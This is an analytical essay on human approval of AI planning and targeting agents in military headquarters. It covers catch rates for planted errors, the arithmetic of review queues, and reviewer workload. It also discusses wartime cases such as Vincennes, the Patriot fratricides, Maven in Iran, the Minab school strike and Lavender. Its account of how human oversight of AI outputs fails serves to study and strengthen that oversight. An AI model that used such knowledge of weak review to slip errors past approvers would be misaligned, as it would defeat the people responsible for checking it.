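Feedback may help train approvers. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. In the second half, more of their checks were aimed at the right risk, though they did not check more often. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement, as one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap.

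The alertness that follows an obvious failure may not last. Participants resolved silent defects in 12 of 24 cases when the defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call it suggestive.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers tend to miss different things. If two people each independently catch 40% of bad plans, between them they will catch 64%. The gain is smaller when some errors are hard for everybody. In the coding experiment, a second independent reviewer would raise the catch rate for the easiest defect from 75% to 94%, but for the hardest only from 8% to 15%. For the hard kind, the headquarters needs a different source of information, such as a call to the unit at the bridge, more than it needs a second person looking at the same screen.

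The second reviewer can also be software. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tested language models as judges of step-by-step plans for agents that carry out physical tasks. The most conservative judge caught 62% to 68% of the errors and almost never flagged a valid step. The least conservative judge caught up to 90% but flagged more valid steps. Newer models may do better.

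In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A second model that searches the planning agent's log for contradictions and shows each one to the officer might therefore be more useful than one that only reads the finished plan.

The best result for a machine second opinion comes from medicine. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, coloured according to the average rating given by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9)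 on diagnostic reasoning overall, which is not the same as the share of errors caught. The trial tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show how much the traffic light did alone. Still, unlike the assumptions display, this remedy improved the quality of people's work in a randomised trial.

All these remedies apply to a finished answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they work. That is another reason for a checkpoint just before the agent starts to search.

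### How a headquarters can measure its own catch rate

A brigade headquarters can plant known errors in plans and count how many its approvers find. It would first collect mistakes that its agent has made, such as an outdated load limit or a fuel stop at an empty depot. A planner who isn't involved in approval would insert one of these mistakes into an otherwise sound draft. The draft would then go to the supply officer through the normal system, among ordinary drafts and with the usual deadline.

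The officer approves or refuses the plan and writes down why. A refusal should count as a catch only if the reason identifies the planted flaw, because an officer who sends back a plan over its departure time has not noticed the problem with the bridge. Ghosh and colleagues scored their participants' written comments in much the same way. The brigade also has to record how many sound plans the officer refuses, because otherwise an officer who refused every plan would get a perfect score.

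A planted error must never reach a convoy. The order system should keep a list of the drafts that contain planted errors and reject those drafts even if they have a valid signature. Neither the officer nor the agent should be able to read that list.

Suppose the officer catches every planted error in *n* trials. This does not prove that the miss rate is zero. As with repeated test runs of a model, the chance that independent trials show no misses is *(1 − m)ⁿ*, where *m* is the true miss rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%:

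*(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty trials without a miss support a miss rate below 5%, and 300 support one below 1%. A single miss in sixty trials raises the upper bound from 5% to about 8%. Ten trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%, though they might look convincing in a demonstration.

The bound applies only to the kind of error that the brigade planted. Dissanayake and colleagues would have reported that people catch 75% of silent defects if they had planted only the refund defect, and 8% if they had planted only the hardest one. A brigade that wants a 5% bound for wrong load limits and another for stale fuel records needs sixty trials of each. It also needs to test more than one officer, because sixty trials with the same officer mostly measure how well that officer catches errors.

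Errors have to be rare in the test, or it will overstate how often approvers notice them. If every third plan contains an error, officers will soon expect errors and read more carefully than they normally would. If one plan in twenty has a planted error, testing officers on sixty errors requires 1,200 reviews, or 300 hours at fifteen minutes each. Most of that time adds no work if the officers are reviewing real plans anyway. A brigade with few plans may have to pool its results with other brigades that use the same agent and display.

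Omissions are the hardest errors to plant. To test for them, the planner has to remove something good. For example, the planner could delete the western road from the agent's list of usable roads and let it write three tidy plans that all cross the eastern bridge. The officer passes only by asking about the missing road. A brigade that skips this test could report an excellent catch rate while its approvers miss the most important flaw in the plans.

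## How much speed and attention does approval cost?

Human checking can use up most of the time that an AI planner saves. In DASH-2, AI tools wrote ten courses of action in about 8 seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to write three, Breaking Defense reported. If an officer then spent one minute checking each of the AI tools' plans, drafting and checking would take 10 minutes and 8 seconds in total. The tools drafted about 120 times as fast as the staff, but the headquarters would get its checked plans only about 1.6 times as fast.

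This calculation assumes that only the machine's plans need a separate check, because the staff checked their own while writing them. If the officer also spent a minute on each of the staff's three plans, the AI route would be about 1.9 times as fast as the staff. One minute is very little time to find subtle errors, such as the wrong sensor for the weather. At 95 seconds per plan, the AI route is no longer faster, and at four minutes per plan it takes 40 minutes, two and a half times as long as the staff needed.

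The headquarters gets ten plans instead of three, which helps if one of the extra seven is better, but the commander will carry out only one. If the agent showed the officer just three plans, checking them would take about three minutes, and the whole process would be five times as fast as the staff's. Showing three plans instead of ten would save seven minutes, while a tool that drafted instantly would save only another 8 seconds. According to the Department of War, two tools in DASH-2 each produced 6,000 solutions in an hour. At one minute per solution, an officer would need 100 hours to check one tool's output.

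Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If drafting takes a share *f* of the whole job and a tool makes drafting *s* times as fast, the job as a whole speeds up by a factor of

*1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]*

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of a tool that drafts 20 times as fast when drafting is a fifth of the work. The whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast, and even instant drafting would make it only 1.25 times as fast. This calculation assumes that each step waits for the one before, so an officer who checks one plan while the agent writes the next saves more time. But if the commander decides at a fixed 8 a.m. meeting, having the draft ready at 3 a.m. instead of 7 a.m. does not make the decision any earlier.

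Drafting can be a small part of planning. In the brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division, a plans officer talked through the operation for twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order, according to the Modern War Institute. The full planning cycle took about 23 hours, so an instant draft would have saved at most another half hour. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says the current version of COA-GPT could "compress planning timelines from days or hours to seconds". That may be true of drafting, but no commander can read and judge a brigade plan in seconds.

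### When plans queue for approval

An approver who handles one plan after another is a queue, like a single counter at a post office. The simplest model of such a queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, needs only the average number of plans that arrive per hour, *λ*, and the number the approver could review per hour without a break, *μ*. The average time from a plan's arrival to the decision is

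*W = 1 / (μ − λ)* hours

If a review takes four minutes on average, *μ* is 15.

| Plans arriving per hour | Share of time the approver is busy | Average time from arrival to decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 40% | 6.7 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 1 hour |
| 15 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 12 plans an hour to 14 adds a sixth to the work but triples the delay. Plans arrive unevenly, and an approver can't use a quiet ten minutes to review plans that haven't arrived yet. Near full capacity, the approver has little spare time to clear a backlog, so each rush adds to the backlog left by the last.

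The model assumes that plans arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most reviews are short but a few are very long. It also assumes that one approver works without breaks or fatigue, at the same speed however long the queue is. Its results are long-run averages. At 14 plans an hour, the delay would take days of continuous work to settle at its average of one hour, so a staff might not see the full delay during a short exercise.

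Real delays can be shorter or longer. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average time to a decision at 12 plans an hour would fall from 20 minutes to 12. But agents tend to deliver work in batches. If ten separate plans arrive together, the last decision comes after 40 minutes, and the average is 22 minutes even if nothing else arrives.

Mistakes that the approver misses also create more work later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that takes an hour to do a task by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review a draft, but 15% of tasks return later with an error that takes over two hours to repair. The average task then takes 51 minutes of human time instead of 60. Yet the average wait is longer with AI unless the team was already busy more than about 76% of the time, because a few long repairs delay all the tasks behind them. The numbers are invented,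 but it follows from the model that AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the job by hand.

### Shorter reviews

An officer with twelve plans waiting will probably read faster. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be reasonable, because every extra minute on one plan delays all the others. In their model, the reviewer checks a draft only if its apparent risk of error is above a threshold, and the threshold rises with congestion. When risky drafts became more common in one of their examples, the threshold rose from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer let through drafts with a 25% chance of error without checking them. A battle is likely to produce both more plans and riskier ones.

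The cost in safety depends on how the catch rate changes with time. Suppose that four minutes gives a catch rate of 80%, and that each extra minute removes the same share of the errors still left, as Bartolucci and Vivo assume for errors that review can find. With the safety case's illustrative figures (10% of drafts bad, 10% of good plans refused) and 14 plans an hour, the results are:

| Average review | Average time from arrival to decision | Catch rate | Approved plans that are bad |
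| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 60 minutes | 80% | 2.4% |
| 2 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 55% | 5.2% |
| 1 minute | 1.3 minutes | 33% | 7.6% |

Halving the review time nearly eliminates the queue, but it also more than doubles the share of approved plans that are bad. A headquarters that measures only delay would record the change as a great success.

### Cognitive load

Time alone doesn't fully measure the effort of approval, because four minutes of reading is harder at the end of a night shift than at the start of a day. Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on a person's attention and memory. Researchers most often measure it with NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. People fill it in afterwards, so it can't be used to warn them during a shift, and researchers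 also try measuring brain activity, variation in heart rate and pupil size.

*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review of research on people who supervise groups of robots, reports that performance gets worse at both very low and very high workloads. An approver who reviews one plan an hour may therefore be no more alert than one who reviews fourteen.

Almost no military measurements exist for planning agents. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) gave the NASA questionnaire to four Brazilian Air Force image analysts, but only after they had written a report by hand, as a baseline for a later comparison with AI.

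More is known about people who supervise robots. The number of robots one person can supervise to a required standard, called fan-out, varies so much with the task that no general limit exists. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) estimated the workload of a commander in charge of more than 100 ground and air robots during a field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The estimates came from sensors for most kinds of workload and from a model for visual workload. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates were above the overload threshold, and the commander completed the missions.

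The study doesn't show that one officer can approve the work of 100 planning agents. It had just two commanders, both trained on the system, and they didn't check each robot's decisions. They selected a prepared "play" and adjusted it, much like a quarterback, as Oregon State University describes it, and the robots found their own routes. According to ZME Science, overload came more often from devising new tactics or reassigning tasks than from the number of robots. Judging an unfamiliar plan is more like devising tactics than starting a play, so an approver would spend all day on the kind of work that overloaded the swarm commanders.

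A sudden rise in demand can also do more harm than a gradual one. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. Changes of two or four drones had little consistent effect on accuracy, but an increase of eight lowered it. After a small decrease, people reported a higher workload than when the number had stayed constant, perhaps because the earlier effort had not worn off. Spotting a missing drone is far simpler than reading a plan, but the results suggest that an approver may need time to recover after a rush.

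One queueing model takes account of that recovery. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes work by Savla and Frazzoli in which an operator's speed depends on how busy they have recently been. The policy that keeps the queue stable at the highest possible workload gives the operator a new task only when recent busyness is below a threshold. Software could likewise hold back the next plan for a few minutes, even when the officer is free.

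### Does drafting turn into checking?

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI lets staffs spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging how uncertain it is. The available measurements suggest that the total work also falls, but they mostly leave out the work of checking the AI's output.

In the Army staff college experiment, the pair with AI agents needed four person-hours, against about seventy for the conventional staff. But Small Wars Journal also reports that the AI team's briefing was only 60% equivalent to the human one. It had no maps or diagrams, and it lacked some risk assessments because the agents had not been instructed to include them. Without the slides that depended on graphics, the briefing was 90% equivalent. If a staff needed 40% of the original seventy hours to supply what was missing, the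 total would be 32 person-hours. They could then spend about 38 more on checking before they had used as much time as the conventional staff, though nobody measured how long proper checking would take.

The 101st Airborne's officers report that their AI tools gave units the wrong designations, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that mark an operation's progress), invented names for control measures and got travel times wrong by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs found these errors, and the officers want every headquarters to name a validator for each type of product. They say that AI left them more "cognitive time" for judgement, but they give no figure for it, and people still wrote the courses of action. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how demanding it is to judge plans that a machine devised.

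Software companies have better records. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they each completed. Output did double, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that volume can increase greatly without ruining quality. However, reversals count only the faults that somebody noticed. Programmers also have automatic tests and can undo a bad change, while a brigade that is ambushed because of a bad plan cannot undo its losses.

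*Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes measuring the time AI saves minus the time spent checking its work. It also warns that this measure can mislead, because reviewers who overrate the AI spend less time checking and miss more errors, so the worst checking appears to save the most time. A military trial would have to report the share of errors that reviewers catch as well as the hours saved.

### Remedies and their price

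Take the approver who faces 14 plans an hour, needs four minutes for each, and takes an hour on average to decide. The queue model gives the effect of five remedies:

| Remedy | Average time from arrival to decision | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review the high-stakes half first | 11 minutes for that half, 109 for the rest | Routine plans wait almost two hours, and so does any urgent plan that the ranking misjudges |
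| Let only 10 plans an hour through | 12 minutes | The approver never sees the other four, one of which may be the best |
| Add a second approver | 5 minutes | Another qualified officer, and a risk that both promise the same trucks |
| Approve the low-stakes half in advance, within limits | 7.5 minutes for the other half | Nobody reads a plan that falls within the limits |
| Take 6 plans an hour and review each for 6 minutes | 15 minutes | Fewer than half as many plans |

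**Ranking plans by stakes** lets the approver give their best attention to the plans that could do the most harm, but it doesn't reduce the work, and it gives a lot of influence to whoever or whatever ranks them. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Colonel Ohlund of the DASH experiments described an arrangement in which the computer triages, prioritises and sequences its recommendations and a person then makes "some final decisions". If the computer ranks a dangerous plan last, a tired officer may spend only thirty seconds on it.

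The easiest remedy is to give planners fewer options. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, explains that British defence researchers made this a design rule for their planning agents, which "must not overwhelm" planners. One of their prototypes took 10 to 15 minutes to answer, so it was unlikely to produce too many options. Current agents are faster, so the headquarters has to impose the limit.

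*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. Managers would track how long items have been queued, the time spent on each item and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Above the maximum, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This limit protects the quality of each review, but plans can still pile up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that when demand keeps growing and reviewers' time stays fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of submissions admitted to review falls towards zero.

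**Adding approvers** has the largest effect in the table, because two people who share a queue are rarely both held up at the same time. But officers who have moved convoys are scarce, and using more of them reduces the staff savings the agent was supposed to provide.

With **advance approval**, a person decides beforehand the limits within which the agent may proceed, as with the swarm commander's plays. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which covers engineers' use of an AI agent to design a chip, calls human review "the major bottleneck". The only remedy it reports is similar, with people thinking through the main constraints before the agent starts. *GURU* (2026) proposes the same for teams of uncrewed aircraft, with a person who sets intent and constraints, handles exceptions and authorises actions.

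The evidence needed before anyone skips a review depends on the stakes. *Counting the Bandages* uses the same rule as for planted errors, which requires about *3/q* error-free checks, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping is acceptable. In its experiment, *q* was 4.5%, so 67 error-free checks were enough, and the AI had written 140 briefs without a natural error. A headquarters that would accept one bad plan in a thousand needs about 3,000 error-free checks of the same kind of plan. It could collect that many for routine fuel deliveries, but few headquarters will ever review 3,000 plans for similar river crossings.

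**Using the saved time to check plans** gives up speed for safety. Under the assumptions above, a six-minute review catches 91% of bad plans, and only 1.1% of approved plans are bad. In the DASH-2 example, an officer with the staff's full 16 minutes could study three AI plans for more than five minutes each. The decision would come no sooner than before, but the rest of the staff would be free for other work.

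### The argument over tempo

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also gets people killed. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* warns that the United States risks entering "a machine-speed fight with a dial-up mindset" and losing its advantage to China. People without a commercial interest make related arguments. The 101st's officers expect to lose their advantage in tempo if Russian and Chinese staffs adopt AI faster. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, a scholar and Army reserve officer points out that agents would allow smaller headquarters. Large ones are easy to find and destroy, as Russia's losses of command posts in Ukraine show. This is a strong argument for using agents, but not for faster approval, because a small staff can still take its time over a decision.

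Critics reply that armed forces are giving up deliberation to gain speed. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) cites claims that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, though it says the degree of human oversight in those strikes is unclear. It warns that technology may come to drive human decisions when people and machines work at such different speeds.

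Drawing on experience as a planner at US Forces Japan, Denzel (2026) argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that slow drafting forced planners to dwell on hard questions. An AI system can produce a balanced, coherent plan before anyone has decided which objective matters most, and the staff may then brief it as if the choice had been made. Denzel's team instead had the models write several competing descriptions of the command's role and looked for where each one failed. The planners then recommended that the commander accept three separate roles. This is one planner's account, not a measured comparison, but it shows that planners can draft quickly with AI and still take time to decide.

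The two sides are often talking about different decisions. Denzel writes about campaigns, where there is usually time for an extra day of thought. Scale AI emphasizes machine speed, but wants lethal and escalatory functions to carry "a higher burden of human judgment" than logistics or planning. Neither quantifies the harm from a minute's delay or the benefit of a minute's review.

Based on the illustrative figures, lengthening each review from two minutes to four would stop roughly one more bad plan for every forty plans reviewed, and would take eighty more minutes of the officer's time. That is worthwhile for convoys that leave tomorrow if the bad plan would have put loaded trucks on a weak bridge, but a ship's crew with a missile on the way does not have the extra two minutes.

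## What has wartime use shown about human approval?

Much of what the public knows about human approval in war comes from disasters, because armed forces seldom hold an inquiry into a decision that went well. Two of the best-documented cases are from air defence, where a crew may have only a minute or two to judge whether an aircraft is about to attack. The crew of an American cruiser misread correct data from its computers in 1988, and an American missile battery's crew believed a wrong classification from its system in 2003.

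### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and reads their transponder codes. The ship shot the airliner down seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

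Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian code, but crew members had told Captain Will Rogers that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. One of them had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and others then interpreted the later data to fit that mistake. Fogarty concluded that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

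Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's findings support a narrower claim, that Aegis measured the height and the code correctly but left the crew to work out what they meant. Its large displays did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to see that the aircraft was climbing. Rogers never overruled the computer. He approved the launch because of what his crew told him about its data, and a commander who hears a staff officer's summary of an agent's plan is in the same position.

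The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system whose computer classifies each radar track, for example as an aircraft or an incoming missile. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its operators could not see the wider air picture.

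The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Ten days later Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units, while the batteries had engaged only nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even very rare misclassifications were likely to kill someone eventually. The task force criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack, and wanted operators to be more involved.

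These cases don't support a general rule about how far to trust a machine, because more trust might have saved Flight 655 and less might have saved the Tornado. In both cases, the approver had full authority to hold fire but lacked one independent piece of information, such as a display of the airliner's climb or a link to another unit's radar. A headquarters planning the next day's operation usually has time to get such information, if somebody thinks to ask for it.

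### Maven and the 20 people who matched 2,000

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding targets and planning strikes, is the closest American forces have come to using a planning agent in a major war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action for that unit, with directions of attack and munitions. RUSI adds that tools within Maven can estimate collateral damage and assess a strike's results. If the same software estimates the harm beforehand and measures it afterwards, an error in its data could affect both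 figures.

Planners using Maven click and drag to do hours or days of work in minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Language models such as Claude summarize relevant documents.

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency predates the war in Iran. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with 20 people using Maven, performed about as well as the American cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq did with more than 2,000. They also write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may be the same finding restated, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

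The comparison is between different units two decades apart, and the corps developed its methods largely in exercises. It also counts only the people in the cell. Albergotti describes thousands of others who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a conflict, and Maven's 20 users still depend on that work. Many of the 1,980 people the cell no longer needed presumably moved data between systems, but some of them may have noticed errors while doing so.

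Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Newer versions may do much better, but the drop shows why an overall accuracy rate is a poor guide for an approver, since someone who expects 60% would trust the system far too much in fog.

### Who reviewed the targets in Iran?

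The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the pace at more than twice that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration was authentic in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*.

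| Period | Reported number | Average interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 hours | about 1,000 targets | 86 seconds |
| 96 hours | 2,000 targets struck | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 38 days | 13,000 strikes | 4 minutes 13 seconds |

Many people can review targets at once, and they can start before the war begins, so the last column does not show how long a person had to review each target. If 50 reviewers had each worked twelve hours on the first 1,000 targets, they would have had 36 minutes for each one, while five reviewers working the same hours would have had under four. Neither the number of reviewers nor the time they took is public.

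It is also unclear what "generate" means here. Albergotti's sources say that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from a list that American analysts have compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list. If the sources are right, AI may have done more to rank and package known targets on the first day than to discover new ones. An approver would have to check the AI's inference when a target is new, and whether the analysts' intelligence is out of date when it comes from the list.

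Human reviewers usually look over the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti, and refer anything odd to software that compares satellite images for changes. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that people remained in charge, citing Army doctrine that commanders keep final approval over targeting. Doctrine is good evidence of who was supposed to decide, but not of how carefully anyone reviewed the targets the night before a war.

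### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A later estimate is that 120 children died, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Public evidence shows that the building was a school. It had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but a wall separated it from the base by 2016, according to satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026). The New York Times (2026) found that watchtowers near the building had been removed, that the school had three public entrances, and that its walls were painted blue and pink and a sports field was marked out. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Evidence that the building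 had become a school was therefore available for about nine years before the strike.

In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. In mid-July Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that Central Command still had the report. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. President Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report," although he accepted that old intelligence might have led to the strike. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes.

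The published accounts of the cause therefore rest mainly on unnamed people who knew about the investigation. According to these accounts, an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the war and recorded that it was a school, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the military's database for developing targets. Analysts reviewed the site several more times without updating that database, as some two dozen senators noted in a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency then passed the building to Central Command with a code that marked it as a military target, The New York Times reported. Central Command used the outdated information to create the strike coordinates, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

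If the chain ended there, the approvers could hardly have caught the mistake, because the flaw wasn't visible on their screens. Albergotti points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones.

Reports in July made the approvers look more at fault. The target-development platform had built-in alerts that the intelligence was out of date and needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The alerts would not have identified the building as a school, but they would have shown commanders that nobody had checked it recently, and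 a new satellite image could then have revealed what it was.

These accounts omit an important figure, the number of targets that carried such a warning. If the warning appeared on 20 targets out of 1,000, ignoring it was reckless. If it appeared on 800, it couldn't help commanders decide which target to doubt, though it should have made them doubt the whole list. Either way, the software apparently let commanders proceed despite the warning. A stricter system would block the release of any target whose last check was too old.

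If checking one target against new imagery takes an hour, which is only a guess, checking 1,000 targets would take 25 analysts a 40-hour week. The senators wrote that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so there may have been time for this. But the military had fewer people for such work than before. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had dissolved its civilian protection mission in the year before the strike and had forced out an adviser who worked on it.

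### Did AI play a part in the Minab strike?

The sources who spoke to Albergotti blame people. They think AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than analysts can, and they say even an internet search could have turned up the school. RUSI also attributes the strike to faulty historical data and a lack of human diligence, but considers it almost certain that AI-enabled tools helped with tracking, modelling or choosing weapons for this target.

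Both claims can be true, since software can flawlessly plan a strike on a building that should never have been on the target list. But the argument that AI would have prevented the disaster needs more support. Claude was part of Maven during the campaign, and there is no public report that it flagged the school. A model that summarises records will repeat an old error in them unless someone gives it access to the analyst's note or asks it to look for schools. It is unknown whether anyone requested the computer comparison of satellite images that might have exposed the change.

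It is also not known whether AI moved the target up the list, who gave final approval, or what that person saw. A good drafting tool might have made the error harder to notice, and an investigation of the data would not detect that effect. A target package with precise coordinates, a suitable weapon and a tidy summary looks like thorough work, even if the entry it is based on is ten years old. Approvers could plausibly miss such an error for this reason, but there is no direct evidence that this happened in Minab.

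The military's handling of the aftermath is a separate problem. Within a week, analysts completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated American responsibility, according to Cohen's sources. The usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence, had not begun by early July. The sources also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. People who are not allowed to read such findings also cannot use them to update a safety case. A US official disputed part of the sources' account, telling Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

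### The September hearing and the military's answer

On 16 September 2026, members of Congress held a hearing on military AI and human rights. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control because AI leaves people less time to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). One witness came from Human Rights Watch, which had called in June for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

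The military has made its case on other occasions. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign and insisted that humans had approved the strike on the school, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.

Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his headquarters often left a lot of information unused because it had too few analysts. AI could get more of that information to the person who decides. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. He considers the use of force acceptable as long as commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgement over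 it.

Votel makes a good point, and Minab arguably supports it, since the note that might have saved the school was in a tool that the targeting database could not access. Deptula's distinction addresses the fear that a machine will fire on its own, but not the witnesses' worry that people approve strikes without enough time or information to judge them. If Cooper is right that humans approved the Minab strike, the missile hit a school even though the military kept its promise that a person would decide.

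### The dispute over Lavender and Gospel

Israel's army has used two AI systems to recommend targets in Gaza. Gospel mainly suggests buildings, and Lavender searches for people who may belong to armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

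If this account is accurate, the review could catch only one kind of mistake, and the approved targets would have been wrong almost as often as Lavender's own list. The army rejected the account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements.

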